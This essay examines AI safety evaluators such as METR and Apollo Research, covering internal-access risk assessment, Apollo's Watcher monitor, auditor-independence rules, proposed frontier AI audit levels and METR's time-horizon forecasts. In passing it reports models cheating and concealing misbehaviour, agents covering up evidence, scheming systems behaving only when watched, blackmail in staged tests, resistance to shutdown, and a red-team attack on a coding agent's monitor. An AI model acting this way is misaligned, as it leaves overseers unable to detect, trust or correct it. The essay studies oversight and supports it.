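METR had already argued in an essay that testing a model just before its public release misses several dangers. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, unlike a car, which can be crash-tested before sale because it mainly endangers the people who buy and use it. METR's examples were theft of the model, misuse by an employee, and the model itself sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Theft remains possible even if the company stops using the model, because the trained model still exists.

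A model can be available inside a company well before its release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. A test run just before release would not show what the model had done during that time.

Testing the model earlier would solve part of this problem, and METR also recommended it. But a model's permissions and the quality of its monitors depend on the company, and they can change while the model stays the same. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot examine them.

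The evaluator also needs to know how the company trained the model. In the summer of 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

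In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior in fairly obvious ways. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that whether they had done so would be "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

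This reasoning could make any result look alarming, because frequent misbehavior is bad in itself and a decline may mean better concealment. METR can avoid this problem only if internal access lets it distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehavior better. It could, for example, check whether the company had trained the model against the company's monitors, or whether those monitors still caught misbehavior that testers had planted. Nobody has yet shown that such evidence would be enough to make this distinction for a very capable model.

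Company-wide assessment also has drawbacks. The Frontier Risk Report appeared two months after the period it covered, and a company could train and start using a much more capable model before the next round. The approach also depends on companies volunteering confidential information, on terms they negotiate. Tests at release are narrower, but they are tied to each new model. METR has continued to do them and regards them as probably necessary, though insufficient by themselves.

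METR has since made the company-level approach more specific. In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes to examine three things inside a developer:

- incidents involving the company's own agents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment;
- whether those agents could get away with serious harm without being caught;
- how much AI is speeding up the company's progress on capabilities.

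METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic dealt with the last of these. METR interviewed employees and analyzed about 11 weeks of internal data, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup. METR's team disagreed somewhat about the result, and Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates. But a test of one finished model could not have shown how fast its successors were improving inside the company, or why.

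### When measurement produces advice

In practice, a careful study of safeguards usually shows how to improve them, which undercuts the claim in step 6 that studying safeguards leaves them unchanged. METR (2026) presented its monitoring experiments as evidence that can inform "what safeguards are necessary and how cheaply they can be implemented". In October 2026, METR also urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security, because agents had begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

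In the "Risk reduction" section of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming from its models' training data, so that a model would have to work out such strategies for itself. METR had also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and was pleased that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models. Many of METR's other criticisms concerned gaps in Anthropic's argument. METR listed six significant issues in an earlier draft of the review and three in the final version, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

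METR's advice about training pressure created a conflict of interest in its later Frontier Risk Report. METR's confidence in monitoring rested partly on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible, so METR was giving the companies credit for a practice close to one it had recommended. The conflict is slight, because METR would lose little by reporting that models' reasoning had become misleading. The conflict would be greater if Anthropic filtered its training data at METR's suggestion and METR then had to judge whether the filtering had made sabotage harder.

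Capability tests can also lead developers to change their models. A developer that learns its model can help with a cyberattack may train it to refuse. If step 6 means that measurement must not affect what it measures, almost no useful evaluation would qualify as measurement. METR's defenders can argue more modestly that evaluators may report a flaw, and even suggest a remedy, as long as the developer chooses and builds the remedy. Under that rule, METR's work still counts as measurement, though its suggestion about training data is closer to mitigation than reporting a flaw is.

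A review of OpenAI's internal monitoring by METR and Redwood Research shows that findings can quickly lead to repairs. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting the safeguards it was using, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so their review describes the system as it was before the repairs. Measuring how well the repaired system works would require another test.

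## The case that evaluators should also build safeguards

Apollo Research wants to build remedies as well as suggest them. It believes that people who know how AI agents fail should help stop those failures. In January 2026 it reorganized as a company, partly so that it could sell tools to help stop them.

Apollo's claim about who should reduce a risk does not follow from METR's claim about what an evaluator must study to estimate it. Someone could agree with METR that a risk estimate has to cover a model's inclinations and the safeguards around it, and still want a different organization to build the safeguards.

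Apollo Research had asked for less two years earlier. The first item in its *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) was "Evaluations alone are insufficient", and Apollo recommended several layers of protection around AI systems. At the time, Apollo described itself as a non-profit specializing in evaluations and did not offer to build those layers.

### From non-profit to company

Until 2026 Apollo worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles legal matters for a project. Apollo announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (2026) that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Such a company can take money from investors, but its directors must balance the owners' financial interests against its stated public purpose.

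Apollo said that safety research and tools were "drastically behind" what the risks from frontier AI required. It argued that a proper response needed a much larger scale, which a company could reach more easily. It also reported fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand. Apollo expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and intended to help shape it.

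The new company paid the non-profit for its intellectual property after an outside firm valued that property. It set up a separate product team and promised to expand its research, with donors still supporting part of the work. It also took on investors and reserved board seats for directors with a special duty to the mission.

### What Watcher is for

The product team started with coding agents. A business that runs one agent can have an engineer read what it does. With hundreds of agents, nobody has the time, so the business must either slow the agents down or accept that one of them may delete data or leak a password. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) explains that Apollo built Watcher so that businesses would not have to make that choice. Watcher automatically reviews the agents' work and alerts people to actions that look dangerous or dishonest. The piece also announces a partnership with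 a networking company whose software collects agents' logs.

Security teams can use Apollo's Watcher to look for repeated failures across all of a company's agents, and an engineer can use it to supervise several agents at once. When Watcher launched in February 2026, Apollo described blocking harmful actions as a future step, and by May it said Watcher could block them. If a coding agent found access keys during an ordinary job and began sending them to an outside server, Watcher would be meant to stop the transfer. A capability test could only have shown the business that the agent was able to send them.

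According to *Apollo's product vision* (2026), Apollo wants its product team to move on to teams of agents and then to companies of agents, where agents might learn to hide their failures if their incentives are badly chosen. It hopes eventually to build something like courts and corporate governance for AI.

According to Apollo Research's home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher is used on trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a month. If the figure is right, businesses want the product. The figure does not show how many thefts or deletions Watcher has prevented.

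### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, made the fuller argument in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal essay that accompanied the January announcement. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running projects that would take a human expert at least six months. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes such systems meaningfully safer and is profitable. His examples include monitoring, interpretability tools and software for running evaluations.

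For Hobbhahn the central question is whether the things customers pay for are close enough to the things that reduce extreme risks. Where they are not, he calls safety products an "actively bad idea". He thinks they are close enough in some areas, on two assumptions:

- Future systems will resemble today's. If the AI that automates research is a scaled-up version of current models, many of today's tools will still work on it. A model's written reasoning may become unreadable, for instance, but Hobbhahn expects agents to keep using code and other readable text for longer when they deal with other systems.
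- Some everyday problems overlap with extreme ones. Few businesses lose sleep over scheming, but many worry about leaks of private data. Access controls that stop a human thief would also hinder a misaligned model, and a builder can adapt a well-calibrated monitor to new kinds of failure.

If both assumptions hold, a company selling such products should learn quickly, because common failures supply far more evidence than rare ones.

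Hobbhahn also explained why this work should be a business. He expected automated safety research to become expensive, and guessed that an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for it in 2026 or 2027. He thought investors usually move faster than donors. He also argued that safety-minded researchers shouldn't leave profitable work to ordinary firms, because the market might take years to form without a push. Ordinary firms would also lack the expertise and tend to react to failures after they happen, which is too late for a catastrophe.

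Commercial work could displace the research it is supposed to support, a danger Hobbhahn calls "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers and then find that developers pay more for capability tests and training environments. Hobbhahn would keep theoretical research and most governance work away from profit pressure. For other work, he relies on founders who care about extreme risks, arguing that they are more likely to stick to a safety agenda than founders who care only about profit.

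That answer is weak by Hobbhahn's own account. He says he worries about motivated reasoning, because someone can nearly always argue that a profitable detour will help safety in the long run. Good intentions do little to prevent this error, since well-intentioned people are prone to it. Apollo's separate product team offers some structural protection, but the separation is weakest for the research closest to the product, in the monitoring team, where Apollo designed a research group and a product group to feed into each other.

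There is no sign so far that Watcher has crowded out evaluation altogether. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November 2026. Under one of them, six people from Apollo are to spend four months inside the company examining whether its models could covertly work against its intentions and whether anyone would notice (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Nobody outside Apollo can tell how much more research it would have done if it had not built Watcher.

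A reader of Hobbhahn's essay who was also thinking of building monitors raised a different problem, that monitors make agents more reliable, so businesses may use more of them and developing AI becomes more profitable. Someone, apparently Hobbhahn, replied that good monitors would make commercial AI more effective but were unlikely to advance the most capable models. The reader answered that their main concern was the extra profit. This objection applies to anyone who builds monitors, whether or not they also evaluate models.

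### Whether one organization has to do both jobs

One way to test Apollo's reasons is to ask whether they would be satisfied if one organization found out how models fail and shared what it learned, while another built the safeguards. A reason that this arrangement would satisfy supports building more safeguards, but it does not show that evaluators should build them.

The shortage of safety tools is a reason for someone to build them, though not necessarily an evaluator. The UK institute responded to a similar gap partly by paying outside researchers. Private firms have responded too. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had funded 106 companies connected with monitoring AI agents. With so many competitors, it is harder to argue that Apollo is still needed to create the market. Apollo could answer that most of them are solving a different problem.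 Its recruitment post *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* described Watcher as one of the few security products that address misalignment, such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. But if so, Apollo could publish what it knows about these failures and let the other firms use it.

Growing demand is a poor argument for Watcher, because the demand Apollo reported in January was for research and evaluations. That demand justifies a larger evaluator, and perhaps a for-profit one. Testing does cost more than it used to. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), one evaluator said that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require his team to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Income from a product could help pay for such tests, but so could higher fees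 or public money.

Apollo has a better case when it argues that real use improves research, because agents at work fail in ways that testers would not think to stage. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* credits the product's default settings to a study of tens of thousands of real coding-agent runs, and Apollo expects customers' experience to improve its research in turn. But an evaluator can get records of real failures without selling anything, as METR did when four developers gave it internal information for the Frontier Risk Report. Customers can also run Watcher on their own computers and keep sensitive logs under their control, which is a selling point but limits Watcher's value to researchers.

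A builder that sells its monitor learns things from customers that it could not learn from old logs, such as whether the monitor interrupts them so often that they complain or switch it off. Apollo itself observes that security measures that slow people down get "circumvented". A monitor that performs well in the laboratory gives no protection if engineers disable it, and the seller will probably be the first to hear that they have. A separate evaluator could learn this from the seller, but only if the seller were willing to pass on bad news about its own product.

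Apollo's remaining reason is that evaluations of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo originally used this to argue for studying how scheming develops. It can also support building safeguards, because if testers cannot foresee how a new model will behave, its users need protection while it runs. However, evaluators need not be the ones who build that protection. When Apollo considered the limits of testing finished models, it proposed that outsiders measure more thoroughly by examining all of a model's later training, including intermediate versions and the rewards it received.

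The same uncertainty affects monitors. Apollo Research's *Science of Scheming* warns that a sufficiently capable scheming AI "follows instructions when monitored", so a clean record from Watcher might reveal little about such a system. Hobbhahn therefore has to believe that today's tools will work on future models even though today's test results reveal little about them. Both could be true, because a method of checking code can stay useful after findings about a particular model are out of date. But he calls this transfer of tools to future models "load-bearing", and he wrote that nobody had yet verified in practice that safety monitoring would meet his conditions.

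None of the four reasons strictly requires one organization to do both jobs. Apollo's best reply is that findings are useful only to someone who can act on them, but AI developers often can. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how government evaluators had found weaknesses in its products and worked with it to resolve them. In September 2026, Apollo attacked the monitor for OpenAI's Codex coding agent, and it says it is helping the company address the weaknesses it found.

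A hospital that only uses coding agents cannot retrain the model and probably cannot write a monitor, so a report about a flaw will not protect it until someone turns the report into a working tool. Another firm could build that tool, but it would lack much of the experience of the evaluator that found the flaw, including a sense of which repairs are likely to fail. It might not even see the report. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), for example, puts every new project at the highest level of secrecy by default and requires staff to justify sharing it more widely.

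Defenders of separate roles can reply that all this requires only close cooperation, not common ownership. An evaluator could share secret findings with a builder under a confidentiality agreement, lend it staff, or test early versions of its tools. Owning the product could even make sharing harder, because an evaluator that sells a monitor may help its competitors whenever it publishes a useful finding. Apollo has kept publishing so far. In July 2026, it released a comparison of 16 language models as monitors of coding agents, along with advice on writing a monitor's instructions, both of which a rival could use.

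The disagreement is narrower for some of the products on Hobbhahn's list. Software for running evaluations is a measuring tool, so an evaluator can improve it without supplying a safeguard it will later judge. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire, another of the evaluators working inside OpenAI, will use its own platform to examine models' internals. Watcher is different because customers rely on it to prevent harm.

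Who the customers are also matters. Apollo's January plan prioritized companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked frontier AI companies to use embedded evaluators who have no other significant commercial business with them. Under the letter's terms, an organization with evaluators embedded at OpenAI could sell a monitor to a hospital, but could not do significant business selling monitors to OpenAI.

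## The case against combining the roles

Accountants in the United States already work under a rule similar to the one that letter proposes for embedded evaluators. An accounting firm may not audit a company while providing it with certain other services. In AI, such a rule would have one organization build a company's safeguards and another judge them. A more radical objection is that evaluators do harm even if they build no safeguards, because their tests help AI companies continue work that nobody has shown to be safe.

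### Self-review and the accountants' rule

The international code of ethics for accountants lists several threats to objectivity. One is self-interest, which arises when an accountant stands to gain from a particular result. Another is self-review, the danger that accountants will not properly judge their own earlier work.

An evaluator can face self-review without making any money. Suppose a research group designs a monitor that stops coding agents from copying access keys, and publishes it for free. A company adopts the monitor and asks the group to test it. The group will try the tricks it had in mind when designing the monitor. If it overlooked a trick then, it may well overlook it again, however honest its researchers are. Selling the monitor would add self-interest to the problem. Putting the builders in a separate team, as Apollo has done with Watcher, may help, but under the accountants'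 code, reviewing work by colleagues in the same firm is also self-review.

The American rule followed the December 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts from investors. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 201 bars the auditor of a publicly traded company from also providing that company with certain services, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, running the internal audit and performing management functions. The auditor can still provide other services, such as most tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained that auditors should not audit their own work, manage the client or advocate for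 it.

The ban applies to each client separately, as the letter's condition would, and auditors may still tell a company what is wrong with its controls. Under a similar ban for AI, METR could still report a flaw in a developer's monitoring. The ban would not cover the research group that published its monitor, because the group provided no service to the company, even though it would be reviewing its own work.

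### What the bans achieved

Researchers have looked for signs that other services make auditors more lenient, and the results are mixed.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found such signs in fees that companies disclosed shortly before the ban. Companies that relied more on their auditors for other services were more likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts, and they made larger adjustments to profits based on managers' judgment. Both patterns can mean that managers manipulated the figures and the auditor let them.

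*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. It found no significant link between corrections and what companies had paid their auditors for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, although Congress banned both. It did find some link for a miscellaneous group of services. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditors learned something from the tax work that was useful for the audit.

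Both studies used fees from before the ban, so they tested the reasoning behind it, not its effects. Lennox (2016), in *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?*, studied the effects of a later restriction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to supervise auditors, had limited the tax services those auditors could provide to audit clients. The affected companies bought less tax work from their auditors, but Lennox found no improvement in their audit quality. The effect of section 201 itself is harder to isolate because the same Act also changed the supervision of auditors and companies' internal controls.

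This evidence gives little reason to expect a large benefit from a ban in AI, and the result on tax services supports Apollo's claim that work on products can improve evaluation. But financial auditors work under detailed standards, face inspections, and can lose lawsuits over bad audits. Those pressures may keep a conflicted auditor honest even without a ban, and AI evaluators face few of them. Mistakes in financial audits are also easier to discover, because a company that corrects its accounts has to say so, whereas an evaluator's mistaken reassurance about an AI model might never be discovered.

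### An auditing system for frontier AI

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose applying much of the financial auditing system to AI. Private auditors with deep access to confidential information would check developers' safety and security claims, and a body like the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. Staff of METR and Apollo are among the authors, though not every author endorses every claim.

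The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The four grades, called AI Assurance Levels, differ in the auditor's access, what could still go unnoticed, and how independent the auditor must be.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some confidential information about it | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Auditor discloses conflicts of interest |
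| 2. Moderate | At least several months; partial access to the internals of key systems, internal documents and interviews with staff | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods for staff who change sides; income from more than one client; disclosed terms |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems | Someone other than the audited company pays |
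| 4. Very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Government probably has to take part |

At level 1, an auditor could report that a coding agent left the access keys alone during three weeks of tests, but would largely take the company's word about how it uses the agent. At level 2, the auditor would verify that the company was running the same model it had tested. At level 3, the auditor would watch over several years for changes that made the earlier result outdated. The auditor would assume only at level 4 that the company might be using every available means to cheat.

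In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded level 1 audits as the best of current practice. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated, though they were very uncertain, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, about $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year above that. They did not think anyone could yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

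At every level, the paper recommends that auditors avoid relying on one client for a large share of their income. Other professions often cap this share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though the paper suggests AI might need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. It also recommends restrictions on non-audit services and a strict boundary between auditing and other work, such as consulting.

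These rules do not specifically forbid an auditor to work on mitigations. Building a monitor for a company it audits would almost certainly cross the boundary, because that is a service to the client. Recommending a repair would not, because under the paper's proposals audit reports should recommend remedies and companies would have a chance to fix problems before the results come out. An auditor could also sell monitors to other customers. The paper notes that income from outside frontier auditing would make it easier to stay under the limit for any one client. By that reasoning, selling Watcher to ordinary businesses could make Apollo more independent of the developers it tests.

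Keeping the roles separate matters most when an auditor assesses safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members, leading AI developers, assess risk in two stages. They first examine what a model can do and then whether their mitigations are adequate, and outsiders can support both stages. An evaluator that had supplied the developer's monitor would be reviewing its own work only in the second stage, but it might still go easy on the developer in the first stage to keep it as a customer.

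### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard for evaluations, called AEF-1. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests AI models and helped develop the standard, has described how it meets the main requirements:

- **Independence.** SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on the results, discloses any funding it does receive, and lets no developer control its research. It chooses its own methods and controls what its public reports conclude.
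- **Access.** SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the ones the developer will release. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what a model could do if someone got around the safeguards. If its access was inadequate, it says so publicly.
- **Transparency.** SecureBio publishes which tests it ran, with what settings and results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but cannot use redactions to hide poor results. SecureBio also indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

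SecureBio's account includes no rule against working on mitigations, but an evaluator that had built a safeguard would have to disclose this as a potential conflict of interest before judging it. Brundage and colleagues write that independence rules like their own feature prominently in AEF-1, but they do not describe a ban on mitigation research either. The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators is stricter, because disclosure alone would not satisfy its condition on commercial business.

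Disclosure is a weak remedy for self-review. If an evaluator discloses that it designed the monitor it tested, readers know to be careful, but they cannot tell which attacks the evaluator failed to think of. Another team would have to attack the monitor to find them.

### Too few experts to separate

The practical objection to strict separation is that AI has too few experts for it. Suppose only six organizations could competently test a model for scheming, and four of them had helped a developer with its safeguards. A ban on combining the roles would leave two to evaluate that developer. The developer could also disqualify a demanding evaluator from further testing by hiring it to build something.

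Brundage and colleagues accept part of this reply. While experts are scarce, they would allow exceptions to the usual independence rules, as long as auditors justify each exception and disclose it prominently. For example, someone who had recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor while someone else led the audit. The same arrangement could work for mitigation, with the people who built a monitor explaining it to the lead auditor, who would then choose the attacks and write the conclusions.

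A lead auditor who lacks the expertise may approve whatever the subcontractor writes. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. But a lead auditor who is responsible for the findings may still not know enough to catch the subcontractor's mistakes.

Scarcity of expertise is therefore a better argument for allowing exceptions to the rule than for dropping it. The argument also applies mainly to specialized tests, such as those for scheming. A lead auditor doesn't need such rare expertise to check whether a company has turned a monitor on, or whether staff respond to its alerts. The argument should weaken as more people learn the work, although they may take longer to learn it if evaluators assign their best researchers to building safeguards.

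### The objection to evaluation itself

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* goes much further. It names METR, Apollo and the UK institute as the leading examples of a harmful project, and suggests that people should perhaps stop the project altogether. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The author is apparently Gabriel Alfour, because the post mentions its author's earlier article about "The Spectre", and a February 2026 podcast credited *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* to Alfour.

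**Evaluations depend on laws that do not exist.** The adviser based this argument on Apollo's account of how evaluations would reduce risk. Apollo had assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action when the results were worrying. "There is no such regulation," the adviser replied. As far as the adviser knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model. The adviser also argued that evaluations drew money and attention away from campaigns for the laws that would make them useful.

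One commenter answered that regulations did exist, citing the EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and claimed that evaluators' work had often helped pass such laws. Others argued that evaluators had to come before regulation, because legislators can more easily make an existing voluntary test compulsory than require one that nobody knows how to run.

The list of laws answers only part of the argument, because a law can regulate AI without requiring an outside audit or forbidding a company to release a model that fails one. States have since begun to meet the first of Apollo's two conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. This supports the commenters'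 view that voluntary evaluation can lead to compulsory audits, although it does not show that evaluators caused the law. A duty to be audited does not by itself meet Apollo's second condition, that a worrying result must lead to action.

The claim that evaluations displace campaigning is harder to assess, because the adviser does not compare what happened with what donors or researchers would have done otherwise. One commenter could not see how evaluations would take anything away from new laws, arguing that both are needed. Another thought that evaluators might develop a culture that suits AI companies and so make strong laws less likely, but complained that the post had not explained this connection.

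**Evaluations put the burden of proof on the public.** Experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction but disagree about how likely this is. The adviser concludes that companies should have to prove their work safe before they continue. Evaluators instead let companies go ahead unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The adviser adds that even the UK institute says its tests cannot establish that a system is safe.

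The commenter who listed the laws was more sympathetic to this argument, but replied that in common-law countries the public already has to persuade legislators to restrict an industry. American drug law changed in stages, and by 1962 manufacturers had to prove their drugs were effective as well as safe. The commenter thought this change had required both a public outcry over a disaster and the groundwork of earlier laws, and expected evaluations to provide similar groundwork for AI.

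The reply explains how the burden of proof might move to companies, but it does not justify leaving it on the public until then. Evaluators can also prolong the delay. Another commenter, who thought the post overstated its case, worried that people who know little about AI may become complacent if they are told that a model cannot yet cause some catastrophe, and later wish that someone had pressed them to take the danger seriously.

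Companies do have to prove their case in some of the evaluators' newer work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, Anthropic had to argue that the risk was low, and METR looked for gaps in the argument. A developer has the same burden in a safety case. But Anthropic volunteered for the review and METR could not have stopped it from using the model, whereas the adviser wants companies to have no such choice.

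**Evaluators depend on the companies they test.** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers control who receives access to a model and in what form. Developers also decide when evaluators get access and on what confidentiality terms, and people move between the two kinds of organization. How much this compromises an evaluator depends on its funding, access and staff ties.

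Separating the people who build safeguards from those who judge them would not answer any of these arguments. A company could pass every independent audit and still be developing something that nobody had shown to be safe. The adviser would probably object even more to evaluators working on mitigations. The adviser already complains in the post that evaluators use public and charitable money to test companies' models for free, and free help with safeguards would add to that subsidy.

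The adviser might object less to some of the propensity research. According to the post, ControlAI now uses Anthropic's blackmail results and a report on models resisting shutdown by Palisade, another research group, more than it uses the evaluators' findings. Both concern what models do in staged tests and are easy to explain to a politician. Forecasts could serve the same purpose if they showed that dangerous abilities were close. But the adviser values such results as warnings, and complains that evaluators consistently avoid mentioning extinction.

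If lawmakers required companies to prove their systems safe, experts would have to check the proof. They would need access to the company's models and enough knowledge to find mistakes, and they must not have helped build the safeguards the proof relied on. The adviser's preferred remedy would therefore make separate roles more important, because an evaluator's approval could decide whether a company was allowed to continue.

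## Do evaluators' forecasts count as measurement?

A forecast of AI capabilities combines a measurement of existing models with an assumption about future ones, usually that a trend will continue. Evaluators can check the measurement by repeating their tests, but they can't check the assumption until they have new models to test. METR's time-horizon chart, the best-known forecast from the three organizations, contains both parts, and both became harder to check during 2026.

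### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. The first suite had 170 tasks. One asked which of four files was a shell script, which took people three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours.
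2. METR runs each AI model on each task several times and scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope of the line gives the time in which the horizon doubles.

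With logarithms to base 2, each model's curve has this formula:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the model's 50% horizon, in the same units as t.
- β is a number that describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

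If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is 50%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine β. The logistic function reaches 80% when x is about 1.39, and log₂ 289 − log₂ 27 is about 3.42, so β is 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41. For a two-hour task, log₂ 289 − log₂ 120 is about 1.27. Multiplying by β gives 0.52, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.52), or about 63%. The same calculation gives about 33% for a 16-hour task.

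A 63% chance of success at two-hour tasks is an average across tasks, and the model's success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon on the first suite was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

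The curve for Opus 4.5 is shallow, which makes the model's horizon hard to estimate precisely. If the model had succeeded on 55% of 289-minute tasks instead of 50%, with the same β, its horizon would have been about 410 minutes. A few lucky runs or easy tasks could cause that difference. METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon was 110 to 1,268 minutes.

Even so, these figures are measurements, because another team could time different people, run the models again and see whether it got similar results. Extending the trend line beyond the latest model is forecasting, whether METR or anyone else does it.

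### Choosing where the trend begins

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. They trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together. When they left out the shortest tasks and fitted the trend only to models from 2023 to 2025, it agreed with the trend since 2019. Extending the trend, they estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

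In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes and gave three doubling times, each fitted to data starting in a different year. The horizon has to double about 2.9 times to go from 320 minutes to 40 hours, a full working week. The table applies each doubling time from November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out.

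| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Predicted horizon in late June 2026 | Horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 28 hours | August 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 17 hours | December 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 11 hours | June 2027 |

The dates for a 40-hour horizon are ten months apart, although they come from overlapping data. At the fastest rate, AI models would reach a one-month horizon around February 2027, more than a year before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues gave.

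There are reasons to prefer either end of the range. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, argued that growth had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, but would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. The post attributed the fast period to reinforcement learning, because developers could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but not once it was a large part. If that is right, the 89-day rate describes recent models well but is a poor guide to later ones.

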